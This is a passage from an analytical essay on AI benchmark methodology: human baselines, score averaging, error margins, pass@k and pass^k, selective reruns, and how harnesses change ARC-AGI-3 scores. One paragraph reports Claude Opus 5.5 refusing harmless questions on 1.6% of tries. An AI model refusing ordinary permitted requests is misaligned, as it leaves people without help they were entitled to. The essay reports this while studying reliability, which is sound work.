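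For most tasks, METR also leaves out failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the failed attempts included, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. A task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest, so an agent that can do it should get a longer horizon. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

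Giving the harder tasks to stronger people might distort the trend itself, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done so. The design of ARC-AGI-3 creates the same problem in its later levels.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

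The method now has too few long tasks with reliable human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. Choices in the analysis also matter more as agents complete most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

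The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The rapid growth is better established than the exact length, because it is expensive to have several experts do a week-long task and many of the human times are estimates.

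### What a benchmark should report about its human baseline

Many benchmarks publish much less about their human results than ARC Prize or METR do. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people it tested. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a human score of 90% came from experts given several hours or volunteers given ten seconds per question.

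In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and they expect much of it to apply in other fields. They cite Wei and colleagues (2025), who complain that developers call a model "above human average" without making clear what level of expertise they mean. Under the standard, a report that uses a human baseline should state who the participants were, how they were recruited, how well they did, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the evaluators got them to perform.

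ARC Prize has published the prompt, the time limits, the pay and the rule for restarts, so another team could run a similar study. It hasn't published the number of sessions it excluded for low effort.

ARC Prize describes the participants' backgrounds and the testing centre but says little about how it recruited them. People who can spend 90 minutes at a San Francisco testing centre on a weekday may not be typical of the public. That matters for a claim about the average person, but much less for the claim that people can solve the games without training.

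The differences between the human and AI tests are only partly clear. ARC Prize says people and models received identical information, but people saw a coloured picture on a screen, while the models in OpenAI's test received each frame as text. ARC Prize acknowledges that its participants had no code interpreter or scratchpad, and it warns against directly comparing people's scores with those of agents that have such tools.

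The largest gap is in the human results. The per-game completion rates and recordings cover the 25 public games, while the official scores come from the harder semi-private games. An average participant might score well below 48% on the semi-private games. If so, a model with an official score of 30% could be close to the average person, or already ahead. ARC Prize could settle this by publishing the average human score and completion rate for the semi-private set, without revealing anything about how the games work.

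## Averaging over tasks and repeated runs

An average human score for the semi-private games would still reduce 55 results to one number, as the official scores for models already do. If a model scores 50% by winning half the games, a user could let it play the kind it wins without help, but a model that reaches 50% by getting halfway through every game would need help with all of them.

Claude Opus 5 seems more like the first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it played four of the five public games it newly beat at or above human level. However, its official score of 30.16% comes from the semi-private set. A Stanford catalogue's entry on *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the 25 public games, so outsiders can't check how each game contributed to the official score.

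### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle score. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and takes the mean of the rest. Here are four imaginary agents on eight games:

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
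| B | 50 on every game | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 62.5 | 100 | 75 |
| D | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 2,000 | 285 | 45 | 45 |

D shows how one extreme result can dominate the mean, as in the Atari scores. But the median can exaggerate a small difference. C's median is twice A's, although C won only one more game. The median can also miss improvement, since C's would stay at 100 if its three failures became near misses.

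A *performance profile* distinguishes agents A and B, although none of the three averages does. It gives the share of games on which an agent scored above each possible threshold. A scored above 40 on half the games and above 60 on the same half, while B scored above 40 on all of them and above 60 on none.

ARC-AGI-3 uses the mean, which is probably the best single choice for it. No game can score more than 100%, so D's problem can't arise. The interquartile mean would hide the differences between strong agents, since one that won 42 of the 55 games and scored zero on the other 13 would get 100%, the same as one that won them all. (The geometric mean, which Crafter uses to reward breadth, would push the first agent's score far down.)

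### What went wrong with three to five runs

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, two training runs of the same program can get quite different scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how badly this had misled researchers. It used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives a program two to three hours of practice on each of 26 games. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five well-known programs 100 times, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see how much luck affected the published medians.

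The published medians put the program OTR ahead of another program, DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Researchers would have needed about 50 to 100 runs to estimate a median well. Even two 100-run samples from the same program could differ by 20%. Small samples also biased the median, though the size and direction of the bias depended on the program. For the program SPR, the typical difference between a five-run and a 100-run median was more than a third of its lead over a rival.

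Since few teams can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended taking the interquartile mean over all runs of all games together and reporting an interval instead of a single figure. Researchers can calculate the interval by *bootstrapping*. For each game, they draw a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and then recalculate the average. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Bootstrapping can't make up for very little data, and with only three runs the intervals were too narrow.

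Some researchers have since adopted both tools. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrapped intervals, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bootstraps the difference between methods. Tests of language models use these tools less consistently. For example, ARC Prize's results page lists scores to a hundredth of a percentage point without intervals.

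### The margin of error on 55 games

If an agent averages 60% on 55 ARC-AGI-3 games, and either wins each game or gets almost nothing for it, we can count each game as 1 or 0. The standard deviation of the game scores is then about √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, or 49 points. Dividing by √55 gives a *standard error* of 6.6 points, which is the typical error from testing these 55 games rather than another 55 like them. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors on each side of the mean, from 47% to 73%. If the mean were the same but the standard deviation were only 10 points, the margin would be less than 3 points.

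The wide margin applies to claims about games the agent has not played. Someone interested only in these 55 games needs to account just for random variation between runs. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar games in general, so the wide margin is the right one. It may even be too narrow, because the designers didn't draw the games at random from a larger collection.

Extra runs reduce this error only if the agent's results vary by chance from run to run. If the agent has a 60% chance of winning every game, four runs of each game would halve the standard error to 3.3 points. If it always wins the same 33 games and always loses the other 22, extra runs do not reduce the error, and the testers need more games.

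The simple formula fails at 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. The *Wilson interval*, a standard alternative, has a lower limit of n / (n + 1.96<sup>2</sup>) when an agent wins all n games. GPT-6.2 won all 55 games, so its lower limit is 93.5%. The scores ARC Prize lists for Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%), Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (96.37%) are all above that limit. One game is worth 1.8 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon trails GPT-6.2 by half a game. These scores are good evidence that all four models can master this kind of game, but they are too close to show reliably which is best.

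### Comparing two agents on the same games

A comparison can be more precise than either score, because two agents that play the same games face the same mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose one agent wins 33 of the 55 games and another wins 27, a gap of 11 points. If they had played different sets of 55 games, the standard error of the gap would be 9.4 points, so the gap could easily be luck. But if they played the same games, and the first agent won all 27 that the second did plus six more, the standard error is 4.2 points and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 19 points.

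McNemar's test uses the same idea. It ignores the games that both agents won or both lost. If the agents were equally good, each of the six remaining games would be equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same agent only about 3% of the time. The test's result depends heavily on how often the agents' outcomes match. If the first agent had won 16 games that the second lost, and lost 10 that the second won, the gap would still be 11 points, but equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

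*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this test to compare different settings on the same tasks, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on every repeat. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because readers tend to reduce them to a yes or no. They prefer an interval for the difference, which seems better for leaderboards, where people want to know how large a gap might be. Outsiders can't run the test or calculate the interval for the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, because they have only the totals. ARC Prize could fix this by publishing each model's result on each game, with the games numbered from 1 to 55 but not named or described.

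### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Programmers who test code-writing models often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k tries succeed. If an agent has a probability p of success on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>.

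If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each independent try, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4) but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). An agent can therefore look unfit for unattended work even when its pass@4 is almost perfect.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate both figures from n recorded tries, of which c succeeded. *τ-bench* does this by counting the possible choices of k tries from the n:

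pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If an agent succeeds on five tries out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four of them. Five of the 15 avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%. All 15 include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Testers then average these figures over all the tasks.

A simpler method replaces p with the observed success rate, c/n, but it overestimates pass^k on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, uses this kind of estimate. GPT-5.2 succeeded all 20 times on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but the paper lists its pass^20 as 11.75%. The estimate counts a task solved 19 times out of 20 as 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, of a full success.

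The differences between models in that study are much too large to come from the estimator. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, the most of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded nearly every time on most of the tasks it could do at all, so it came second on pass^20, at 46.89%, despite coming fifth on single tries, at 58.31%.

An agent that always solves half the tasks and one that solves every task half the time have the same single-try average, 50%. Over eight tries, the first solves 50% of the tasks at least once (pass@8) and 50% every time (pass^8), while the second solves 99.6% at least once and 0.4% every time. Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%,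 so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Pass@k supports the claim that an ability is within a model's reach. This claim is relevant when someone can easily check the answers, for example by running tests on code, or when a single success would do harm. Pass@k needs a correction for guessing, because four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. Pass^k supports the claim that someone can hand over a task without checking the result. It depends heavily on k, because any agent with some chance of failure will fail eventually. A report should therefore choose k to match how often the user will need the task done.

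### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied the stricter standard to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Models answered in a single turn without tools, so the test is not interactive, but the same arithmetic applies. Each model tried each question six times.

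The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their estimated chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right (four tries at each of four variants) averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew when whole families were scored, with Claude Opus 5.5 falling 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

Most of the drop reflected in the 86% comes from asking four different questions, rather than from the best models answering the same question inconsistently. Requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the top five models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when all four tries at a question had to be right, so it answered nearly every question either always correctly or always wrongly. A user who repeats a question that Astra got wrong will usually get the same wrong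 answer. Four different questions at 97.5% each would give 90.4% if the failures were independent, close to the 92.4% Astra scored on families. Inconsistency lowers weaker models' scores more. GPT-6 Luna fell from 74.8% to 60.9% when it had to get the same question right four times.

The result also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because Kelly and colleagues tested people on only one version of each question, a limitation they acknowledge. Those people got 90.8% right. If they did equally well on the other three versions, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four right only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions of the same difficulty.

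A rule that requires 16 successes in a row also magnifies failures that have little to do with skill. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, which alone lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless, which is fair when the score is used to judge how dependable the service is. A score used to judge how well the model sees and reasons should exclude refusals.

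*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' consistency between runs has improved more slowly than their accuracy. A rising single-try score may therefore exaggerate how quickly agents are becoming fit to work alone.

### Rerunning only the bad games

Repeated runs can also inflate a score if testers choose which ones to keep. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, openly states the rule for choosing results with a harness called Schema. The team ran the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8, reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result for each game. The final score was 98.98%. A second version began with GPT-5.6 Sol, reran the low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting, and reached 95.35%.

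Such a rule raises scores even if the second model is no better than the first. An agent with a 70% chance of winning each game averages 70%. If its testers rerun only the losses and keep the better result, the average rises to 1 − 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 91%, because some unlucky losses become wins while lucky wins stand. Rerunning every game and averaging both results would leave it at 70%. Rerunning losses does not raise the score on games that the agent always wins or always loses.

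In reinforcement learning, a program called CURL ranked ahead of another program, DER, on its published score, which came from a method that reported maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same method, it did far better than CURL's published result.

A reader on Hacker News made a similar complaint about Schema, comparing its rule to trying until you get a high score. Another replied that companies also give easy work to juniors and pass hard problems to senior staff. The reply has some merit, since a system that calls in a stronger model when a cheaper one fails is a sensible product, but such a system has to recognise the failure by itself. An agent can see whether it has won a game, but it can't tell whether it scored below 80 without the human baseline, which it wouldn't have for a new game.

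The rule is harder to defend for a benchmark that counts actions. If the first model wins a one-level game with a baseline of 100 actions in 200 actions and the second wins it in 100, their runs score 25% and 100%, and the rule keeps the 100%. Yet the system as a whole took 300 actions, which would score 11%. Keeping only the better run leaves out exploration that RHAE is supposed to penalize.

Schema's real score may still have been close to 99%. ARC Prize lists another agent, baseline1, at 99.0% on the same games in July 2026, at a cost of $400, though it doesn't verify such entries. Comparing Schema's first-run scores on all 25 games with the stronger model's first-run scores on the same 25 would separate the effect of the better model from the effect of a second chance.

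## How the software around the model changes the score

Schema's developers used their own harness and switched models partway through, so their 99% score doesn't show how much the harness or the models contributed. A cleaner experiment changes only the harness and keeps the model and games the same. If the score barely changes, readers can credit it to the model. A large change means that the score partly measures the harness, and readers then have to decide whether the harness's contribution counts as part of the capability the benchmark is meant to test. OpenAI ran such an experiment on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and ARC Prize published a larger one in September. Both varied how much of the current game the model could remember.

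### Three ways to handle a long game

A language model stores nothing between requests. Each time the harness requests a move, it must send all the information about the game so far that the model is meant to use. That information has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can process at once.

Current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and a harness can keep or discard it. Suppose a model works out on move 5 that a blue block slides until it hits a wall, and plans to park it on a switch. A harness that discards reasoning keeps the move and any short note the model attached, but deletes the plan. On move 6 the model has to work out the game again from the grids, and may reach a different conclusion.

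According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. It also used *rolling truncation*, dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. The sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions. A model that finished it in that many would by then have lost its first moves on the level and everything it had seen on the previous five.

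*Compaction* replaces old messages with a summary. Forty frames take up about 164,000 characters, but a page of notes could record what each key does and which theories have failed. The model keeps these conclusions but loses the exact frames, so if the summary records a mistaken rule as fact, the model can no longer check the rule against those frames.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, since the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. They ran it on the 25 public games in two ways. With ARC Prize's harness it scored 13.3%. When they retained its reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. (The 7.8% comes from harder games, so it is not the starting point for this comparison.)

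RHAE doesn't count tokens, so the token saving could not raise the score directly. But it fits OpenAI's explanation that Sol had been working out each game from scratch on every turn. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to work out a game and 500 more to choose each move. Over 50 moves, it writes 175,000 tokens if it works out the game again every turn, but only 28,000 if it retains what it worked out the first time.

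OpenAI published one score for both settings together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. It also measured its limit in tokens, while ARC Prize had used characters, but this probably made little difference because OpenAI's models use about one token per character when reading the grids. OpenAI sells the interface that offers these settings, so it had an interest in the result. ARC Prize, which had no such interest, found an even larger effect in its own test of a later model.

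Some coverage drew conclusions that the test didn't support. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 58% of its public score. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. This estimate is rough, but it is better than treating the two sets as equal.

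### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses for its official tests. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them, the *Standard* harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

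| Reasoning level | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

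ARC Prize's summary compares the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but the two scores come from different reasoning levels. At the same reasoning level, changing the harness raised the score by 36 to 80 points.

Across reasoning levels, Astra's scores ranged over 45 points with the Standard harness but only 3 with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning and the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness by 34 points. This suggests that much of Astra's reasoning with the Standard harness went into recovering what the harness had discarded. The Standard scores alone would make it look as if the games themselves required that reasoning.

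In the Standard column, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% with low reasoning, though more reasoning ought to help. Luck could explain the gap but is not very likely to, because the gap is about 18 points and its standard error is at most about 8, even if the two runs are treated as separate samples of games.

ARC Prize's article doesn't explain the reversal. One possibility is that a model with private reasoning off reasons in its visible reply instead, where the harness can keep that reasoning as notes. At the low setting, the model would do a little reasoning in private and lose it after each move. If this explanation is right, the recordings should show that Astra's notes are longer and more useful with private reasoning off than with it set to low.

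In the bottom row, where reasoning is switched off, the adapter still raised Astra's score by 61.5 points, even though there should have been little or no private reasoning for it to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game and compacting it. Running the adapter with one feature switched on at a time would show whether the same is true at the other reasoning levels.

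With better memory, the adapter runs also cost less at every reasoning level and took less than a third of the time in total. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Because this comparison excludes combinations that Astra solved with only one harness, it shows that the adapter reduced the tokens needed for success, as well as making success more frequent.

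### From half a percent to a hundred

The harness now matters to the benchmark's history because ARC Prize's official scores no longer all come from the same setup. The table gives some of the main semi-private results since launch. The last column has no figures for models before September because ARC Prize tested them only with its common harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Common harness | With provider's memory features |
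|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

The common-harness figures for the last three models come from a press report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher figures come from ARC Prize's results page. That page lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's best run with the adapter, and Faisal confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon earned their high scores with an adapter. Fable 5.2 almost certainly used one too, because its 97.72% is so far above its common-harness score.

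When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News sites, including Constantin's own, The Next Web, then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin later pointed out that Astra had used the Provider Adapter and Sol had not, so part of the improvement attributed to the new model came from new software.

But the model also matters, so Constantin's headline, which attributes the score to the harness and "not the model", goes too far in the other direction. With ARC Prize's common harness and maximum reasoning, Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model, Astra, scored 62.7%. The change of model therefore accounts for about 55 points of Astra's 99.9%, and the adapter for another 37. Similar memory features raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, even on easier games, so the adapter's effect also depended on Astra's own ability.

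Part of the 55 points may still come from a change in the common harness. OpenAI described the July version as a rolling record of moves and brief notes, whereas ARC Prize says that in the September version the model keeps chosen notes for the whole game. If the later version preserved notes that the earlier one would have dropped, Astra had an easier test than Sol. Rerunning Sol with the September software would settle this at little cost.

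Either way, the best common-harness score rose from about 0.5% to 81.2% in less than eight months, so most of the progress since launch can't be due to the adapter. Progress has also been uneven. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 72.44% in September, but xAI's Grok 4.7 got 10.05% the same month. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small got 2.55% in November, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous, non-interactive benchmark in the series.

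The harness also changes the order of the leading models. With the common harness, Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the memory features it is 2 points behind. Gemini 4 Argon almost ties with Fable 5.2 when it has its provider's features and trails by 31 points without them.

The common harness lowered Fable 5.2's score by about 17 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. These unequal drops matter more for validity than the size of the scores, because a 30-point drop for every model would make them all look weaker but still compare them correctly. Luck could account for some of Fable's lead over Astra, which is about six games, but Argon's 31-point deficit is much harder to attribute to luck.

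These models' adapter scores are now too close to perfect to distinguish them. The common harness can still produce different scores, but the differences mostly reflect how well each model performs without its provider's memory features.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information a model needs to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions. A plain harness also exposes weaknesses, such as poor note-taking, that a good product would hide.

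OpenAI replies that people don't use its models this way. It trains them to reason privately with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and both ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, keep that reasoning and summarise long conversations. A test that removes this reasoning measures a version of the system that few customers use. OpenAI adds that a model had previously done surprisingly badly on a public benchmark because a generic harness dropped its reasoning.

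Testing every model with the same software can still be unfair. If one company trains its model to write careful notes and another trains its model to rely on retained reasoning, a harness that keeps only notes favours the first company's model. The software may not have been identical either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, the common harness gave Anthropic the kind of advantage it was meant to prevent.

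The human baseline gives another reason to retain the model's reasoning between moves. The testers could remember their earlier thinking, so a tester who formed a theory on move 5 still had it on move 6. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is much closer to the conditions of the human test. It may give the model an advantage, since a model can reread its earlier text word for word, while the testers had to rely on memory.

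The adapter's main drawback is that outsiders can't inspect it. ARC Prize doesn't see the reasoning state that OpenAI's system preserves, so it can't check what passes from one move to the next. Each provider also builds its own memory features, so adapter scores reflect those features as well as the models. Buyers want to compare the two together, but this makes it harder for researchers to tell whether the model itself has become better at learning.

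François Chollet moved closer to OpenAI's position. In a response reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were available to all of a provider's customers and not developed by the provider for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder interpreted this as a concession that ARC Prize's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

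In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score on its leaderboard, with labels. This is the right decision because the two scores support different claims. A high adapter score is the better evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar game. A high Standard score shows that the model can also decide for itself what to remember, which would matter to anyone who builds it into their own software without the provider's features. However, the labels have to appear wherever the scores do, and the results page shows only one unlabelled score for each model.

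### General memory and help with particular games

Chollet's distinction is easy to apply to compaction, which any customer can switch on for any task, but harder to apply to the many harnesses outside teams have built, because most combine general tools with some adaptation to the games.

The Duke harness, an early example, is a coding agent that can read files, search them and run commands. Its developers designed it around a few of the public games, including ls20 and ft09. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on other games, with and without the harness. On a variant of tr87, the model scored 0.0% without it and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0.0% in both cases.

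Opus 4.6 evidently had the ability to understand tr87, and originally scored zero because it had no way to store and search what it had seen, or to calculate with it. The bp35 result shows that missing tools aren't always the problem. The model's score of 0.0% means that it didn't finish even the first level, so better tools didn't help with whatever it had failed to grasp there. Two games are far too few to show how often a harness like this helps, but they show that an average gain can hide a change from failure to success on one game and no effect on another.

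NVIDIA (2026) used a more elaborate agent called AVO, which it first built to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO plans, writes code, tests it and revises it. Its memory persists over long jobs, and a supervisor program can step in when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and replaced the tools and evaluation with ones for the games. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO finished every level of the public games and scored 100%.

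AVO partly passes Chollet's test. Its core wasn't built for ARC-AGI-3, and its earlier work on chips is good evidence that the core is general. But NVIDIA built the tools that connect it to the games specifically for this benchmark. Such tools may only press buttons, or they may also identify the objects on the screen. Whether the result reflects general ability depends on how much those tools contribute to solving the games.

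NVIDIA describes the result as raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. That baseline appears to be the model's official score, which comes from the semi-private games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* likewise compares 99.95% with 30.16% for another general-purpose agent kit built around Opus 5. Outside teams can play only the easier public games, so both comparisons exaggerate the gain. A fair baseline would be Opus 5's score on the public games with ARC Prize's harness. Even that comparison would not show how much the developers had fitted their systems to games they could study in advance.

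Memory and code tools do not guarantee a high score. According to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a harness with both, and it scored 5.2% in May 2026 at a cost of $2,912. Symbolica's agent had already scored 36% in March, with an older model and under a slightly harsher formula. Some readers objected that Symbolica's prompt gave detailed advice on how to play this kind of game, while its developers said the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Running Symbolica's agent again without that advice would show how much of the difference between 5.2% and 36% came from it.

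Tools that run code extend what a model can do more than memory features do, and the human testers had no such tools. ARC Prize gave them to GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra also scored 99.9% on the benchmark without such tools, using the Provider Adapter, which only improved its memory.

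### Where the harness is the point

ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle treats the harness as part of the entry. Teams may design any harness they like around an open model, but the entry has to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize. According to ARC Prize (2026), its entry used a small open model that played by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the competition with 72.56%. Alexis Fox, who helped develop the Duke harness, won the best paper prize with co-authors. Their method gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did, and lets it search that history with code.

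*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test a theory with a short series of moves, then write files recording the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The files remain available when the context window fills up. They serve much the same purpose as a provider's compaction, but anyone can open them and see what the agent saved.

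The score is high for a system that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. In ARC Prize's own tests, the best score for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, was 5.81%, but those tests used different games and a different model, so the gap can't be attributed to the memory files. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware, trained it on recordings of agents at work, and in one selected entry switched to weights from further training after six hours. Frieder concludes that the result came from many choices together, not from any single component. Measuring the effect of the memory files would require running the same system on the same games without them.

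## Checking that points cannot be earned without the capability

An agent can earn points without the capability that a benchmark is meant to measure. It may press the right keys by luck, exploit a fault in the grading program, or repeat a solution that the model saw in training. Testers can check for this by running agents that plainly lack the capability and seeing how many points they get.

### Random play

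The simplest of these agents presses keys at random. *ARC-AGI-3* describes runs of up to 50,000 random moves, which check that nobody can win a level by accident. In runs of up to a million moves, random play must not win any level after the tutorial. Another million-move run covers all the levels and also checks for crashes and other defects.

A million random moves are too few to establish that a lucky win is extremely rare. If one attempt at a level takes 100 moves, a million moves allow 10,000 attempts. Even if all of them fail, the chance of winning could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Under ARC Prize's stricter limit, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

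For a more exact figure, ARC Prize maps levels as *state graphs*. Each point on the map is a distinct state of the game, and each arrow is a move that leads from one state to another. A program begins at the opening position and tries every valid move. It adds each new state to the map, or merges it with an identical state that it has already reached by another route. If m moves are available in state s, and move i leads to state s<sub>i</sub>, the chance of winning from s by random play is

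W(s) = (1/m) Σ W(s<sub>i</sub>),

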